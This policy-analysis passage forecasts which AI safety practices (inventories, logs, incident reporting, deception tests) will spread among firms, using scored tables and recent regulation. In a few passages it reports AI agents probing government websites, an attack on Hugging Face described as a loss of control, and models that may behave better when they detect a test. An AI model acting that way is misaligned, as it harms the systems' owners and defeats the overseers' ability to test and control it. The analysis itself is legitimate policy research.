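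1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

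Much of this resembles SR 11-7, the bank guidance, which also relied on independent reviewers and a responsible board. The accord is far shorter, though, and doesn't explain how to test a model or what result would be acceptable.

The accord was largely Meta's idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg circulated the draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

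The text contained no penalties and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In early December the companies accepted some deadlines after meeting a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

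| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit so narrowly that it misses the main risks. Readers might then mistake a favorable report for approval of the whole system. Another auditor asked for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones. Both writers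 work for firms that sell audits and could gain from strict qualifications, but they are right that the accord leaves a gap. Illinois will bar auditors with a financial interest in the developer, and the accord has no such rule.

Consumer protection law could give the accord some force. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public promises about safety. If a signatory announced an independent audit and then hired a firm that did no real checking, a state attorney general could try a similar claim.

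The accord may also lead to a text that governments can cite. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. If the companies publish their minimum standards in January, a legislature could copy them, as California did with the safety frameworks. But the December commitments call only for "internal" standards, which the companies could keep private.

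### Insurers

Insurers could charge more for bad practice, which the accord doesn't do. So far there is better evidence that some of them want to avoid the risk than that they are pricing it. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January 1, 2026, it has offered them optional terms that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, according to an opinion article in American Banker. These policies normally pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The same article cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. The starting number was probably small, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021.

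An exclusion leaves a business with more of the loss from its AI. Suppose a bank pays a vendor $200,000 a year for an AI assistant, and the assistant gives customers bad advice that costs the bank $3 million. American Banker notes that vendors' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees. Without insurance, the bank would recover at most $200,000 and bear the other $2.8 million itself. The exclusion therefore raises L in the decision rule and gives the bank more reason to apply a safety practice everywhere, but it doesn't specify the practice, which the bank still has to find in someone else's text.

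An insurer that does cover AI has a reason to ask how the applicant controls it, and an applicant that answers falsely can lose its coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could do the same to a company that falsely claimed to log its AI agents' actions.

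The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, has written its own certification standard, AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the accountants' institute AICPA now offer it together with SOC 2, a security examination that many software vendors already undergo for their customers. The package includes quarterly technical tests of the agents themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent tests, and a customer worried about what an agent might do would probably learn more from them than from an audit of the vendor's management.

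Insurers have less leverage than the card companies had with PCI DSS, because a firm that fails an insurer's AI questions can usually buy a policy elsewhere or go without. There seems to be no published data on how many insurers ask about AI, what they ask, or how many companies hold AIUC-1 certificates.

### Which framework do firms say they use?

No one seems to have published a survey of which AI frameworks a representative sample of American companies follow. Consultants' surveys tend to cover other questions. American Banker cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature model for governing them. That is useful evidence of a gap between plans and governance, but it doesn't show which framework companies follow, because a "mature" model could be based on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC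 42001 or a company's own document. Deloitte also sells advice on AI governance, so it gains if executives feel unprepared.

Certificates are better evidence than survey answers because they require an outside check. But they can't show whether ISO/IEC 42001 is overtaking NIST's AI RMF, because NIST doesn't issue certificates and firms can download its framework without telling anyone.

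## Which AI safety practices are likely to spread, and which are not?

The seven conditions for spread draw partly on theory, so they need a test before anyone forecasts with them. The table below applies them to six older rules. A rule scores 2 for each condition it clearly met, 1 for each it partly met and 0 for each it didn't meet, so the maximum is 14. The Orange Book has two rows because vendors built the C2 functions into ordinary products but mostly sold class B labels separately.

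| Rule | Hard to confine | Leverage | Outside checks | Public text | Penalty | Cheap to extend | Durable | Total | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, C2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Major operating systems |
| Breach notification | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | All 50 states |
| PCI DSS | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | Nearly all firms that take cards |
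| SR 11-7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | Finance, at home and abroad |
| SP 800-171 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | Little beyond federal work |
| Orange Book, class B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Few civilian buyers |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Wide, at least as a vocabulary |

C2, breach notification and card security have higher totals than SP 800-171 and class B, which matches how widely they spread. The totals are badly wrong for two other practices. The Cybersecurity Framework is tied for the lowest total, yet companies and state legislatures across the country cite it. SR 11-7 has the same total as breach notification, but there is little sign of it outside finance.

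Cost explains both misses. The framework's vocabulary was almost free to adopt, while a retailer that copied SR 11-7 would have to pay validators. The three rules that were cheap to extend all spread widely, but three of the four expensive ones did not. The fourth, PCI DSS, spread because the card companies could impose it on almost every merchant at once. These cases suggest that a practice spreads widely if it is cheap to extend or if its author can impose it on nearly the whole market.

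Seven rows can't establish much. People still study these rules because they were prominent, and rules that failed within a year left few records. Anyone who scores the rules now also knows how they turned out, and some of the scores could reasonably be different. For example, the Cybersecurity Framework would earn a point for leverage if President Trump's 2017 order to federal agencies counted.

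All six rules also had a public text and lasted through several administrations, so the comparison can't show whether those two conditions matter. This limits how well it applies to AI, where NSA keeps its threshold secret and a new president could reverse much of the current policy.

### Scores for eleven AI practices

The next table shows how likely each AI practice is to spread in the form that institutions were promoting at the end of 2026. "Likely" means the practice has about a two-in-three chance or better of being ordinary by the end of 2028 among similar firms that no rule requires to adopt it. "Unlikely" means the chance is one in three or less.

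| Practice | Hard to confine | Leverage | Outside checks | Public text | Penalty | Cheap to extend | Durable | Total | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories of AI systems | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Likely |
| Published safety frameworks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | Likely |
| Activity logs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Likely |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Likely |
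| Access control and weight protection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Likely |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | Uncertain |
| Limits on the use of data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Likely |
| Independent validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Unlikely |
| Tests for deception or sabotage | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Unlikely |
| Tests for discrimination | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Uncertain |
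| Vendor limits on military or surveillance use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Unlikely |

The forecasts use the totals but give extra weight to cost and to whether firms already have their own reason to adopt a practice, because the totals alone gave the wrong result for two of the past cases. "Similar firms" also means different things in different rows, since any business can keep an inventory but only a company that develops models can protect unreleased weights or publish a frontier safety framework.

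### What buyers ask and what companies disclose

Vendor questionnaires are the best evidence that firms without government contracts are also being asked about AI. Thousands of organizations use one standard form to check their suppliers' controls, according to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon*, which announced more AI governance questions for the form's 2026 edition. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has gone further by publishing a set of AI controls for cloud services. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports 247 control objectives and 320 questions in the current version.

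Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a vendor can post its answers to the program's AI questions in a public registry. A higher level of the program also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. No government requires retailers to consult the registry, so if they used it, the practice would be spreading by choice. But there seems to be no published count of vendors that have answered the questions or of buyers that have read the answers.

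Many buyers apparently don't ask their vendors about AI yet. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, a guide on an anonymous website, cites a September 2025 survey of 136 organizations. Only 15 percent had put AI clauses in their codes of conduct for vendors, and only 14 percent had audited at least half of their vendors. The guide predicts that 70 percent of buyers will require evidence by 2027, which would be a very fast change.

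Company filings show much more awareness. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 public companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) found that 48 percent of companies cited AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16 percent a year earlier.

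A company can easily add a sentence about risk to its filings, though, and that sentence protects it if investors later sue. Only 2.7 percent of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise by 2025, up from 1.5 percent in 2021. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that just over half of the hundred largest companies disclosed board oversight of AI, and that fewer than a third also disclosed a formal AI policy. This roughly fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling. Filings are good evidence that companies worry about AI, but very weak evidence of which safety practices they follow.

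### Inventories and activity logs

Bank and insurance regulators already ask for inventories of AI systems. Most other practices depend on having an inventory, since a company can't log or test a system it doesn't know it has.

Even regulated firms find the list hard to complete. RiskTemplate's *72% of Banks Don't Know Which Vendors Use AI* (2026) reports an industry survey in which 72 percent of financial institutions were only "partially aware" of which vendors used AI. RiskTemplate sells compliance documents, so it benefits from this worry, but health care has a similar problem. In April 2026 an industry council noted that many health organizations have incomplete or outdated vendor lists. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) urges them to add AI disclosure terms to their contracts.

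Inventories of AI tools will probably become common, though many will have gaps. A hospital can list its own chatbots in a day, but it may not notice when its billing software supplier adds an AI feature in a routine update. RiskTemplate says that most vendor-risk teams have one or two people for more than 300 vendors. If each vendor's answers about AI took half an hour to read, 300 vendors would take one person 150 hours, or nearly four weeks, which a large company can spare.

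NSA's 2024 security guide, ISO/IEC 42001 and a standard the EU is writing all support activity logs. Nobody seems to have published a count of ordinary businesses that log their AI agents. The forecast relies more on the history of C2, whose audit logs spread because vendors built them into their products. Vendors of AI agents have similar reasons to build in logs, because they need records to find faults and bill customers correctly.

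Lawyers will have mixed feelings about logs, which can show what a company's agent did and didn't do but may also give the company's opponents the best evidence against it. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that on August 3, 2026, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack on Hugging Face. Some companies will respond to the legal risk by deleting logs after a few weeks, so they would still keep logs, but the logs would be much less useful.

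### Protecting models and data

Access control limits who can use a system and what an AI agent can open or change. For developers, it includes protecting model weights from theft. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to write rules on this, and California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

Developers have a strong reason to protect model weights even without a rule, because a stolen copy could help a competitor as much as a foreign government. Guarding only the military's copy would also gain them little. How strong the protection will be is less certain. It is fairly easy to stop a careless employee, but the measures needed to stop a determined intelligence agency could slow a developer's own researchers considerably. Ordinary businesses will probably extend their existing login and permission systems to AI agents, since insurers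 already ask about those systems.

GSA's AI clause now sets detailed federal limits on the use of data. GSA issued the final version in September 2026, and it took effect on October 19. GSA adopted it as a temporary departure from its regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The June draft already prohibited vendors from training models on government data, according to PubKGroup.

The clause also limits what the government can claim from a vendor. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause protects "Background Data", such as reference works that a vendor created before the contract or independently of it. If a legal publisher sells an agency an assistant that searches the publisher's encyclopedia, the agency's rights in the answers don't extend to the encyclopedia, even when an answer quotes it.

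*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that, in the final version, subcontractors must follow the clause only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The change makes the clause easier to comply with, but it also lets subcontractors confine the requirements to government work by keeping government data on separate systems, much as manufacturers do with controlled unclassified information (CUI).

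Private customers already want similar protection, and large developers' business terms commonly promise not to train on a customer's content without permission, so extending that promise can win sales. The most useful part of GSA's clause for private buyers may be its definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works. A drug company might want the same protection, because its questions to a chatbot could reveal which disease it is studying. By contrast, the limits on what a government may take from its vendors can spread only to other governments.

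### Incident reports and safety frameworks

The state frontier laws require developers to report a narrow range of serious incidents, but in 2026 developers disclosed a good deal more. On September 25, OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, although it had found no sign of a compromise (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). SB 53 probably didn't require that disclosure, since no one was hurt.

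OpenAI was already under investigation in several states, so its openness may not last or spread to companies under less scrutiny. But reporting an incident takes little effort, and a developer that hides one risks having an outsider reveal it. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the research group Transluce disclosed an attempted hack on an Education Department website that appeared to come from OpenAI's agents.

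European law also has a gap in its reporting requirements. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that developers had to report the Hugging Face attack under the EU's AI Act but might not have to report future incidents. Voluntary disclosure will therefore matter even for companies that sell in Europe. It is much less likely among businesses that use AI but don't develop it, because outsiders can't easily learn when a company's agent has deleted the wrong files.

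Published safety frameworks will probably spread to most of the frontier developers that state laws don't cover. They cost little to produce, especially for a developer that already publishes a report on each model. Under SB 53, such a report can satisfy the disclosure rules if it contains the required information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

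The frameworks' light requirements also limit what they achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them the most detailed voluntary risk management used in the field, but says their effectiveness is uncertain. They tend to cover only some risks, and unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, they rarely set a numerical limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it is legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework under SB 53.

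The same study suggests that companies building products on a frontier model could use its developer's framework to see what risks they might inherit. Frameworks could then have some influence on ordinary contracts. For example, a hospital's lawyer could ask a vendor which framework covers the model in its product and whether the developer must announce changes to that framework. There is no good evidence yet that lawyers do this.

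### Tests of AI systems

*Independent validation* is unlikely to spread outside finance because it is expensive. Bank regulators made it routine for ordinary models but left generative AI out of their new guidance. At a hypothetical $50,000 per system, a hospital group with 40 systems would spend $2 million, and it might have to spend much of that again when vendors replaced the underlying models.

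A cheaper substitute for independent validation could spread more widely. GSA's clause requires a vendor to tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or performance. The government can also run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice of a change, access to the new model and a chance to test it. This is one blogger's advice and doesn't show that any buyer has followed it. But a firm that saved 200 of its own past cases could rerun them on each new model for little money. These tests would miss problems that an independent validator might find, and the staff who chose the product would probably be judging their own choice.

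*Tests for dangerous capabilities*, such as helping someone build a weapon, have support from NSA, NIST's testing center, the states and the EU. The largest American developers already run them, but it is uncertain whether the tests will spread further because other developers seem less interested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a range of outside testers. It gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral.

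The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety measures, and its grades depend on its reviewers' judgment. But Mistral ranked last even though it signed the EU's code of practice, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the year that SB 53 took effect. Rules that require developers to assess a danger have evidently not made them equally careful. A business that rents a model has even less reason to test for such dangers, since it would need chemists or security experts to interpret the results.

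*Tests for discrimination* compare how a system treats people of different races, sexes or ages. Insurance regulators and some states encourage them, but Colorado has repealed the broadest law. Companies do see a legal risk. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a study that found the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias in their annual reports rose from 70 to 146 in one year. That is under a third of the index, and a company can mention bias without testing for it.

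GSA's clause adds a complication because "bias" can mean either ideological slant or discrimination. An early draft required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", which mostly concerned ideology. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that technology companies objected and that most of that language was removed. The government can still test a model for bias, but a model that treats both political parties evenly may reject older job applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, so employers will have to look elsewhere for a way to test for discrimination. Discrimination suits under ordinary law may push large employers and lenders toward testing even if no AI law does.

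*Tests for deception or sabotage* check whether a model misleads its operators or secretly works against their instructions. The EU's code calls for developers to assess loss of control, and California's definition of an incident includes some kinds of deception, but neither sets a standard test. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, so passing such a test proves less about a model than passing an emissions test proves about a car.

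Leading developers act on such concerns. On September 28, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers worried about unauthorized behavior, Ortutay reported. No known law required the delay. But the practice is unlikely to spread far beyond the leading developers, because smaller developers and companies that build products on rented models have no agreed method and no customers who could judge the results.

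### Vendor limits on military and surveillance use

Competition among vendors has helped the Pentagon oppose vendor limits like those Anthropic defended. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all now allow military uses they previously banned.

The vendor also has trouble checking whether a military customer respects its limits. After news reports linked Claude to a strike on a school in Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, according to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026).

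Civilian agencies have become a little more accommodating. GSA's June draft pulled back from the March demand for a license covering "any lawful Government purpose" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But Wiley reports that the final clause still overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it. A vendor might keep a ban on surveillance in a civilian contract if the ban didn't contradict the clause, but such bans are still far from being a default.

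### Observations that would prove the forecasts wrong

The table below gives each forecast and what, if observed by the end of 2028, would count against it. A forecast that a practice's spread is uncertain would be wrong if the practice became nearly universal or nearly disappeared.

| Practice | Likely route | Observation that would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Questionnaires and examiners | A broad survey finds that most large companies outside finance don't keep one |
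| Activity logs | Vendors' products | Leading AI agents come with logging off, and most customers leave it off |
| Weight protection | Developers' own interest | A theft reveals that developers guard commercial copies far less than military ones |
| Incident reporting | State laws and publicity | Developers return to disclosing only what the law requires |
| Limits on the use of data | Contracts and customer demand | Large vendors begin training on business customers' content by default |
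| Published frameworks | State laws | Several developers withdraw theirs after Congress overrides the states |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Government agreements and state laws | Nearly all developers outside the state laws publish results, or nearly none do |
| Discrimination tests | Lawsuits and insurance examinations | Most large employers require them from vendors, or insurers stop running them |
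| Independent validation | Vendors' test reports | Ordinary hospital and retail contracts require it |
| Deception tests | Safety frameworks | Questionnaires ask for a named test, and auditors repeat it |
| Vendor limits | A developer's bargaining power | The Pentagon accepts limits stricter than the law from several large developers |

Some of these observations would require data that nobody now collects. Checking the inventory forecast, for example, would require a survey of ordinary companies instead of a compliance firm's customers.

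### Why records spread more easily than limits

The practices likely to spread mostly concern security and record-keeping. Those unlikely to spread mostly restrict what people may do with a model or examine what the model might try to do. This is because, as in the invented example of the office assistant, extending a log to every customer costs little, whereas a ban on a profitable use is expensive to extend and easy to limit to certain customers.

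Records also help people who have no interest in AI safety. An engineer can use a log to find a fault, and an accountant can use an inventory to cancel unused software. A test for sabotage has fewer uses. If outsiders can't judge the result, a firm that skips the test has little to fear from customers or courts.

Questionnaire writers can take security questions from NIST's catalogue, but they have to write their own questions about deception and decide which answers are acceptable.

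### Could a serious incident change the pattern?

The past cases may be a poor guide here, because they provide almost no evidence about limits on a product. Five of the seven rows in the first table concern security standards or frameworks, and none of the rules governed what a company's customers could do. California's emission limits are a better comparison for a safety limit on AI models. They restricted the product itself and still spread, partly because officials could measure cars' emissions.

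Incidents can also change behavior much faster than procurement rules do. Observers considered the Hugging Face attack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). By August 19 OpenAI was strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Within another week it had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In late September it paused training of its most advanced models. If one attack with limited damage could prompt these changes, an attack on a hospital or power grid might make tests of a model's behavior a condition of sale within months.

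Most of the evidence so far comes from one company under investigation, and the remedies were partly ordinary security measures. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the lesson of the attack is not that AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Ortutay cites other critics who blamed security lapses at the companies. If they are right, the natural response is to isolate test systems and restrict what agents can reach, which would strengthen the existing pattern.

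After the ChoicePoint breach of 2005, states copied the duty to notify customers much more readily than any standard for good security. After a serious AI incident, legislators would probably start with the rules that are easiest to write, such as reporting duties and the power to shut a system down.

If investigators traced a death to a model's deception, testing for deception might spread further, because juries and insurers would ask why the developer hadn't done it. But they would still need a test whose results they could trust. Until researchers have one, a law that requires testing for deception may mainly produce reports that developers did the testing.
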